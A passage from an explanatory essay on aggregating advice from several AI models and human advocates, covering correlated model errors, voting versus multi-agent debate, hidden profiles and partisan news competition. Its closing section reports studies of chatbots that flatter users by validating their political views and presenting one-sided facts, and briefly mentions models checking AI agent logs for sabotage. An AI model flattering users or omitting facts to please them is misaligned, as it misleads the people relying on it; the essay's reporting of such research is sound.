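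An omission has the same effect as the outdated price list. If all five advisors leave out supplier A's delivery record, each leans toward B, and the average leans just as far. The formula understates this problem if the slant is the same size on every question, because variance measures only how much errors differ from one question to the next. A constant slant adds to the error but not to the variance.

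Votes have the same limit. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the formula to the share of models that answer a question correctly. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and r is 0.6, this share has a standard deviation of at least 31 percentage points, however many models vote. On some questions, most of the models will still be wrong.

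### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But tempting options don't easily explain why models from the same company shared more mistakes, or why more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

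In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The difficulty of the questions did not seem to explain the trend.

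Some newer studies measure r directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers from different models would count as only 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from a single model correlated at 0.91, which would reduce 30 answers to the equivalent of 1.1. Consulting different models is therefore only slightly better than asking one model repeatedly.

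In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, so combining all three would remove only about 15 percent of the error variance. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this difference may come from the choice of questions, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster miss in the same direction.

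Correlated errors can cancel most of the benefit of a vote. Three models that are each right about 82 percent of the time should reach 91 percent by majority vote if their errors are independent. When *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three such models, whose errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, the majority was right 82.9 percent of the time. A vote can also do worse than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3 percent, while the best one alone scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

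Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. They might all miss the first question and each miss a different one of the other three. Or each pair might miss a different question together, with all three getting the fourth right. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both cases. But in the first case no model has the right answer to the first question, so choosing among their answers can't help there, while in the second case at least one model is right on every question.

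Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured these joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers. Every model missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

Building the advisors differently may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with a "decision model", which returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. On the decision model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Human graders may have followed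 conventions that weren't in the instructions, and if so, some of these "errors" were reasonable readings. Test questions have a similar problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and in some cases where the models agreed on an answer, the test itself was wrong.

These studies count wrong answers on tests and do not measure what models leave out of open-ended advice. Models trained on much of the same text might overlook the same considerations, but we can't infer how often from multiple-choice scores.

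### What agreement is worth

Suppose a user asks two models a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The table shows what she can conclude from their answers.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree | 68% of the time | 87% of the time |
| Chance they are right if they agree | 94% | 84% |
| Chance either one is right if they disagree | 50% | 50% |

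The models with correlated errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. A user who doesn't know about the correlation would be 94 percent confident when she should be 84 percent. Disagreement is rarer but more useful, because it shows her which questions she should look into further before relying on either model.

People don't always use disagreement well. In three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin gave people an AI recommendation together with a second opinion. Participants relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When participants could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes avoided bad recommendations without rejecting more of the good ones.

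Explaining a disagreement may help people more than just reporting it. Omer Reingold, Judy Hanwen Shen and Aditi Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked people to spot deceptive reviews with a model's help. Showing them an explanation for the opposite verdict reduced their overreliance on the model without lowering their overall accuracy or clearly improving it, so the dissent mainly made people more cautious. Neither study tested whether people allow for correlated errors when two models agree.

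### When each advisor knows something different

Even honest advisors who reason perfectly can be unanimous and wrong. Suppose suppliers A and B start at even odds, and each fact doubles the odds for the supplier it favors. Three advisors all know the four facts that favor B, and each knows a different two of the six facts that favor A. Each advisor puts the probability of A at 20 percent, so all three recommend B, and averaging their probabilities gives 20 percent again. If they pooled their facts, they would have six for A and four for B, and would put the probability of A at 80 percent.

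This is another hidden profile, a problem Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did. In discussion, the groups focused on what everyone already knew and on what supported their existing preferences.

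Arithmetic partly explains why shared facts dominate group discussion. A group hears a fact if at least one member who knows it brings it up. If each member of a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. A fact known to only one comes up 30 percent of the time. Shared facts would therefore come up more often even if nobody were biased or afraid to speak.

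Letting the members talk longer would raise both chances, but mentioning a fact doesn't guarantee that it will affect the decision. In Greitemeyer and colleagues' study, groups whose members took turns as advocates mentioned more unshared facts but still solved few hidden profiles. AI advisors make part of the problem easier, because a user can ask each one for a written list of every relevant fact before any discussion starts. She still has to make sure that the combined facts change the decision if they should.

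### When discussion improves an estimate

Exchanging views can also help or harm groups of people who are estimating a number. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that when people saw one another's estimates, the estimates converged but the group did not become more accurate. In a 2018 study, Joaquín Navajas and colleagues had 5,180 people answer general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then discuss some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers.

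One plausible explanation is that the people in the first study saw only numbers, while those in the second could explain their reasoning and correct each other. The groups in the second study also didn't talk to one another, so a mistake in one group could not spread to the rest.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted this procedure for three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, trying to agree. They estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast results at the 2026 World Cup.

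On all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the three models' first answers. For the jars, the squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164, or about 16 percent. The models improved less when they saw one another's numbers but didn't talk.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of one model on two of the tasks, and these groups gained nothing from discussion. The copies had more time to think too, which suggests that extra time alone doesn't explain why the mixed groups improved. But the best single model, answering alone, still beat the mixed groups on three of the four tasks. This was Google's model for the jars and the football, and Anthropic's for the papers. Letting several models discuss a question may therefore be a good choice, unless the person asking knows which model is best for it, in which case asking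 only that model is probably better.

### Voting and "multi-agent debate"

In the debates discussed so far, the two sides had opposed goals and a separate judge chose between them. Computer scientists also use "multi-agent debate" for a cooperative procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over a few rounds. No copy has to defend an assigned answer, and a majority vote usually decides the final one. Du and colleagues found that this procedure made models more accurate on mathematics and factual questions.

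A majority vote alone also makes models more accurate, so the early results did not show how much debate contributed. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used seven tests and five copies of a model to separate the effects of voting and debate.

| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five copies, no exchange | 76.9% | 72.4% |
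| Best of nine kinds of exchange | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Exchange did better than one copy alone but worse than an immediate vote. For the Qwen model, the vote's whole lead over exchange comes from a test of simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and the exchange that did best overall scored 76 percent. The two were level on the other six tests combined. For the Llama model, the vote was still ahead when the arithmetic test was excluded.

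Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why exchange adds so little. A model's belief can be pictured as an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. When it receives an answer from another copy with the same belief, it adds a ball for that answer. There is a 60 percent chance that the answer is right, which raises the model's belief in the right answer to 4 in 6, and a 40 percent chance that it is wrong, which lowers that belief to 3 in 6. The average is still 60 percent. A belief that behaves this way is called a martingale, and more rounds of exchange don't improve it on average.

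Discussion among advisors can make their majority vote less accurate. If three advisors are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65 percent of the time. If discussion brings them to agreement without making any of them more accurate, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

The urn counts only answers, so it treats good and bad arguments as equal. But a model may recognize a proof when it sees one, as Laughlin described in human groups. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons did matter. In one of the models studied, another copy's reasoning with the final answer removed moved the reader about twice as far as the answer alone.

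But Batra and colleagues also found that persuasion improved accuracy little. They compared three copies of a model debating with three copies reconsidering their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the first vote in two of three models, and the gain in the third could be chance. In all three models, debate raised the share of questions on which every copy gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone. After 12 rounds, three debating copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone. When the copies initially split two to one and later all agreed, they usually settled on the original majority's answer.

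Exchange can also lower accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three agents, drawn from three models of very different ability. On common-sense questions, all ten teams scored lower after two rounds of exchange than in their first vote, though some of the drops were tiny. On a test of general and professional knowledge, one mixed team fell from 40 to 28 percent. Models often changed right answers to match the others'. On school mathematics, where a model can check another's steps, six of the ten teams improved.

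Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues may have gotten better results from mixed groups because they chose models of similar ability, so no strong model was outnumbered by two weak ones. Their tasks also asked for numbers or ratings, where moving partway toward a better answer helps. Mixing models helped in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small language models, where mixed teams overturned 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities and teams of identical models overturned 43 percent. But in the same study, three rounds of discussion among three agents did no better than a vote over nine separate answers, which used the same amount of compute.

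Requiring the advisors to agree seems particularly risky. Carro and colleagues found that when three copies of one AI model had to agree, their panels were about 10 points less accurate than panels that simply voted.

### When to poll and when to stage an exchange

Polling is the better default when the advisors have the same information and the question has a definite answer. Collecting separate answers takes less work than running a long discussion and is usually about as accurate. Polling models from different developers is better than polling copies of one model, and testing them first on similar questions with known answers is better still. If one model is clearly more accurate than the rest, adding the others' votes may only dilute its advice.

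A discussion among advisors is worth the extra effort when they have seen different evidence, or when one of them can show the others something they can check. A contract clause that only one advisor has read meets both conditions. If the advisors only have different hunches about next year's prices, averaging their estimates will probably work as well as a discussion.

A cooperative exchange offers little protection if the advisors have their own aims, and even adding a separate opinion can then backfire. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which a biased expert who would tell the truth as the only advisor may stop doing so once the leader also hears from someone else.

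The judge should collect each advisor's answer before the advisors see one another's, whichever method she chooses. Afterwards, if three advisors agree, she can't tell whether each reached the answer independently or two copied the third. She can also use the first answers as a fallback vote, see where the advisors disagree, and ask those who later change position why they did.

She should also collect the facts behind each answer. If the manager in the hidden-profile example asked only for recommendations, she would get three votes for B and might stop there. If she also asked each advisor to list every relevant fact, she could merge the lists and send the result to all three. Each could then name four facts for A that it hadn't known. If an advisor changes its answer but can't name a new fact or a mistake in its earlier reasoning, she should count its first answer.

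## Partisan news media as a test of competing advocates

In a trial or an AI debate, the same judge hears both advocates. American cable news has had rival advocates since 1996, when Fox News began broadcasting as a more conservative rival to CNN, but each viewer chooses which to watch.

Competition between outlets could bring their audiences closer to the truth or closer to each other, and either can happen without the other. Suppose two newspapers cover the choice between suppliers A and B. One prints only the six facts favoring A, the other only the four favoring B, and two readers take whatever they read at face value.

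| What the two readers see | Their probabilities for A | Gap between them | Average distance from the correct 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the paper for B | 6% and 6% | none | 74 points |
| Each reads a different paper | 98% and 6% | about 93 points | 46 points |
| Both read both papers | 80% and 80% | none | none |

When both readers rely on the newspaper that argues for B, they agree completely and are badly wrong. If one switches to the rival newspaper, their average error falls, but they then disagree widely.

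### Why rivals may slant further

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) gives an example of two newspapers slanting a story by omission, without stating anything false. The unemployment rate rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper, under the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that unemployment has reached 6.3 percent but doesn't give the earlier rate. The other, under "Turnaround in Sight", reports that it inched up by 0.2 percentage points but leaves out the level.

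In their model, readers like news that confirms what they believe but dislike heavy slanting. If these two preferences are equally strong, a newspaper does best by reporting a figure halfway between the data and the belief it caters to. Suppose readers' beliefs about the economy are spread evenly from −1 (very gloomy) to +1 (very hopeful), and the figure in the data is 0. A paper with no competitor caters to the middle and reports 0. Two competing papers cater to −1.5 and +1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief, and report −0.75 and +0.75. They move apart because readers are then less likely to switch for a lower price, so both can charge more.

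When all readers share a belief, competition doesn't remove the slant either. If every reader's belief is at +1, a single paper would report 0.5. Two competing papers would each report 0.5 too, and the only difference would be a lower price.

Someone who reads both newspapers gets all the facts if they slant in opposite directions, because each prints what the other omits. If they slant in the same direction, she learns only what the less slanted one prints. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition itself. But this benefit goes to a hypothetical "conscientious reader" who reads everything. The average reader, who buys one paper, gets more slanted news than before.

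### When a rival keeps an outlet honest

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, argue that the effect of competition depends on where the bias comes from. Competition works well against bias that readers don't want, such as censorship. In a model they adapt from Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, a government bribes newspapers to bury a damaging story. Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the government, and a paper that printed the story alone would earn $3 million from it. Each paper needs a bribe of at least $3 million, so the government can afford to silence three papers but not four.

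Competition can also restrain owners with a political agenda. In the 1870s, newspapers reported that congressmen, most of them Republicans, had taken bribes in the Crédit Mobilier affair. Republican papers at first called the story a slander and left out many of the key facts, but they eventually printed as many of these facts as the Democratic papers did. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the editors feared losing credibility, since some readers would learn the facts elsewhere. If so, the Democratic papers helped inform even people who read only Republican ones.

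Bias that readers want is harder for competition to correct, and how well competition works depends on why they want it. Some people choose a like-minded outlet because they believe it is more accurate. They may stop trusting it if a rival shows that it left out an important fact, which gives the outlet a reason to print the fact. Other people choose it because they enjoy hearing their opponents criticized. They already know it is one-sided, so exposing an omission doesn't drive them away. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to deter outright distortion and the omission of major facts, but are less sure that it deters subtle spin.

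Competition between outlets with the same politics may increase disclosure more than competition between opponents. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Impact of Local Market Structure* (Brocas, Carrillo and Wilkie, 2011), a study for the US communications regulator, models outlets that each want to influence the audience's decision. In the model, two outlets with opposing views withhold or obscure some of what they know. If each also has a competitor with the same view, the more informative of the two wins their shared audience, so both have a reason to disclose more. In a laboratory test, information improved when the number of outlets rose from two to four, and again when it rose to six. The participants who played the audience learned to spot outlets that withheld information and gave them a smaller share of the market. Real viewers may penalize a channel less for withholding information if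 they like its omissions.

### Better informed and further apart

Competition among news outlets can increase disagreement even when no outlet slants its coverage. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) models outlets that have no political aims and readers who reason correctly. Each outlet has a limited number of journalists, so covering one aspect of a policy thoroughly means covering others less well.

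A health-care law, for example, might change the quality of care, the budget deficit and the number of people with insurance. Everyone wants better care, but people disagree about deficits and redistribution. A single outlet that sells to everyone has good reason to investigate the quality of care. As more outlets enter the market, each targets a narrower audience, and coverage moves toward the aspects of the law where preferences differ.

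Perego and Yuksel find that each reader becomes better informed about what matters most to her, at a lower price. But readers now learn about different things, so their opinions of the law diverge, and fewer of them know whether it would improve care. In a large enough society, everyone gets worse policies on average, and lower prices don't make up for the loss. Fact-checkers would find no errors, because each outlet reports honestly on the part of the law it chose to cover.

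*Manufactured Ignorance*, a theoretical paper from July 2025 by Jann and Schottmüller, argues that news outlets may deliberately make their reporting less informative so that their products are harder to substitute for one another. The outlets can then charge more, even though their audience started without any bias.

### Fox News and votes

The spread of Fox News let researchers study what happens when a new advocate enters the market. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable systems in about 20 percent of US towns added the channel. In *The Fox News effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) argue that chance largely determined which towns got it, after adjusting for a set of town characteristics. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had arrived. They estimate that the channel persuaded between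 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) studies Fox News's effect on voting using the channel's position in the cable lineup, which affects how many people watch it but is unrelated to the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting. The paper estimates that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among people who watched an extra 2.5 minutes per week because of its position. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing one partisan channel could shift vote shares by up to 6 or 7 percent in later years. That figure comes from a model of how viewers' opinions develop, not from an actual removal.

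These studies are strong evidence that a partisan channel can change votes, but there is no correct vote to compare against, so they don't show whether viewers became better informed. Fox News may have told some viewers true and relevant things that other channels omitted. It may also have replaced a fairly balanced account with a one-sided one. DellaVigna and Kaplan say the effect could reflect either temporary learning by rational voters or lasting persuasion of less rational ones.

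### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

An experiment from September 2020 measured what viewers believed as well as how they voted. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, recruited regular Fox News viewers who rarely watched CNN and were willing to try it. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they randomly chose some of these viewers and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks. To be paid, participants had to pass short quizzes about the programs, and they answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports 763 participants in total. About 40 percent were in the paid group, which watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

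The two channels covered different news that month. According to Broockman, Fox News concentrated on race and protests, and barely told its viewers that infection rates were much higher in the United States than in other countries or that President Trump had made mistakes in handling the pandemic. CNN gave far more time to the pandemic, but was far less likely than Fox News to report Trump's successes, such as the agreements in which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain normalized relations with Israel. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". At least where the reports are true, it is one-sided truthful argument by a television network.

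Three days after the payments ended, people in the paid group considered COVID-19 a more important issue than the others did. They were also more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots. They rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale, and were less likely to think that Fox News would report something bad about Trump. Their opinion of CNN and their trust in Joe Biden didn't improve, and there was no measurable effect on how they voted.

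Participants' beliefs about the fraudulent ballots became more accurate, since there was no such plot. Their new view that the pandemic was a more important issue is harder to classify as more or less accurate, because people can agree on the facts and still set different priorities. The experiment also mostly replaced one advocate with another, because it asked participants to watch CNN instead of Fox News. Viewers who switched heard about the infection rates but may have missed the agreements with Israel. The results show that committed partisans don't simply reject what the other side tells them, but they don't show how accurate partisans would become by following both channels.

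When the payments stopped, most participants went back to Fox News. Two months later, Lempinen reports, their opinions had almost completely reverted.

Few people choose to watch both sides. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, linked viewing data to surveys and official records. They found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that relatively few of those who watch their own side's channel also watch the other's. Online habits seem less fixed. Aguiar (2022), in *United Facts of America*, describes work by David Rothschild, a researcher at Microsoft, who found that television audiences stay in the same echo chamber month after month, while people online drift in and out.

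### The other side's news on Facebook

In 2018, the economist Ro'ee Levy tried a much lighter intervention with more than 37,000 American Facebook users. He invited some to subscribe to the pages of up to four liberal outlets and others to up to four conservative ones. People who accepted saw more of those outlets' posts and visited more news sites with the same slant. Levy reports in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) that news from the other side made people slightly less hostile toward the opposing party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions.

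This brought people slightly closer to each other but did not change their opinions. The amount of exposure may explain why Broockman and Kalla found a change in opinions and Levy did not. A few extra posts in a news feed are easy to scroll past, while the Fox News viewers spent hours watching CNN and had to remember what they saw. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from outlets on the other side than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both. A person who wants to hear both advocates may therefore hear less from one of them without knowing it.

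Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, suggest that partisans avoid the other side's outlets partly because they judge them by negative and inaccurate stereotypes. They argue that these stereotypes persist because partisans so rarely see the outlets' reporting. Seeing it could then improve their opinion of an outlet, although a month of watching CNN did not improve the Fox News viewers' opinion of CNN.

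### Hearing both sides at once

People who hear both sides usually hear them at different times. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether this timing matters. In one experiment, people read arguments about the Patriot Act, an American counterterrorism law. Some arguments stressed security and others civil liberties.

When people received opposing arguments at the same time, the arguments tended to cancel out. When they received them at different times, many gave more weight to the last one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought more carefully about the first argument instead kept the opinion they had formed from it. Two voters could therefore hear the same arguments during a campaign and reach different conclusions because they heard them in a different order or paid different amounts of attention.

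A trial reduces this problem by having the judge wait to decide until both parties have finished, but a news audience has no point at which both sides have finished. Someone who watches Fox News in September and CNN in October has heard both sides, but may remember only CNN's coverage.

Opposing arguments can cancel out without leading the audience to the right answer. The Patriot Act experiment couldn't test accuracy because it measured support for a policy, which has no correct level. On a factual question, two equally forceful speakers might leave viewers 50 percent confident in a claim when the evidence supports 80 or 99 percent confidence.

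### Equal time for unequal evidence

Journalists call it false balance when a report gives two sides similar space and so misrepresents how the evidence is divided between them. If 97 of 100 specialists hold one view and three hold another, a program that invites one guest from each camp may leave viewers thinking the specialists are evenly split, even if both guests are sincere and everything they say is true.

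The obvious correction is to tell viewers about the 97 and the three. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether that is enough in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel favored each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side.

The participants who read the two comments perceived less agreement among the experts. They also distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were divided. When the experts largely agreed, these participants were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments had these effects even though the participants had all the numbers they needed to correct the impression.

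Koehler measured what people thought experts believed, so we don't know how much people's own beliefs about the issues changed. The minority's comments may have contained good arguments, which could reasonably make an open-minded reader less sure. But that wouldn't explain why readers underestimated the agreement among experts just after being shown how many were on each side.

Partisan advocates can produce false balance without a journalist's help. In a study by Lind and colleagues, law students acting as advocates made a lopsided case look closer than it was. An editor who wants to avoid this has to judge how strong each side is before giving out airtime, even though competition between advocates was supposed to show the audience that.

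### How the news differs from a courtroom

Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that the argument for having opposing lawyers would fail if half the jury heard only the prosecution and the other half only the defense. An electorate that gets its news from partisan channels is in roughly that position. The theory of disclosure under competition assumes that the judge hears whatever each side reveals. When people choose which side to hear, an advocate can publish the facts the other side left out and still not reach the people who lack them.

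Advocates in the news also don't have to answer each other. A defendant who ignores the plaintiff's best evidence will probably lose, but a channel that ignores a damaging story may lose nothing if its viewers never hear about it elsewhere. The Republican papers of the 1870s eventually had to respond because many readers saw more than one newspaper. Until 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them, which put opposing advocates in front of the same audience. Jann and Schottmüller's model offers some support for such rules, because in it better news may require limits on how far outlets can differentiate themselves. But these rules can lead to false balance if broadcasters treat contrasting views as equally well supported.

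Finally, no common judge weighs the two cases and gives a verdict. An election produces a decision, but each voter bases her vote on the facts she happened to receive. If 100 voters had to choose between suppliers A and B and all read both newspapers, they would all favor A. If 60 of them read only the paper for B and 40 read only the paper for A, B would win 60 to 40, because the result would depend only on how many people read each paper.

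### Choosing an AI model that agrees

People can also choose which AI models to ask about politics, and early experiments suggest that they prefer models that agree with them. In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones more often. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in opinions mainly to a one-sided presentation of facts, and participants' enjoyment of agreeable chatbots to the validation.

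The participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's terms, they resemble readers who choose a like-minded paper because they think it is accurate. Competition should help such people if a rival can expose what the chatbot left out. This is harder than with newspapers because a rival can't read users' private conversations, but an outsider could still test how the model answers simulated users with different politics.

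People may also accept a neutral model. In another 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate 24 models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most models leaned left on many of the questions. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. The researchers did not offer Republicans a right-leaning model, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred one. Neither study tracked which models people kept using in everyday life.

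A slanted model can also influence people who don't share its politics. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with models that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or none. People tended to move toward the biased model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN were similarly open to persuasion, so people's choice of sources could matter a great deal.

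The comparison with partisan media fails when a model adapts to its user. Fox News shows every viewer the same program, so it has to pick a position, and CNN can pick a different one. A chatbot that agrees with everybody effectively has an audience of one. This matches the case in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model where all readers share a belief and competitors slant in the same direction. Suppose a manager who already leans toward supplier B asks two agreeable models from different companies. Both may give her only the four facts for B, in which case comparing their answers won't reveal the other six. She would have learned more from two newspapers with opposite politics, because neither would have been tailored to her views.

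However, a second opinion is much easier to get from a chatbot than from a television channel. Broockman and Kalla had to pay people $15 an hour to hear the other side, whereas the manager can ask for the best case for A by typing one more sentence. She can also ask without saying which supplier she prefers, so the model has no stated preference to cater to.
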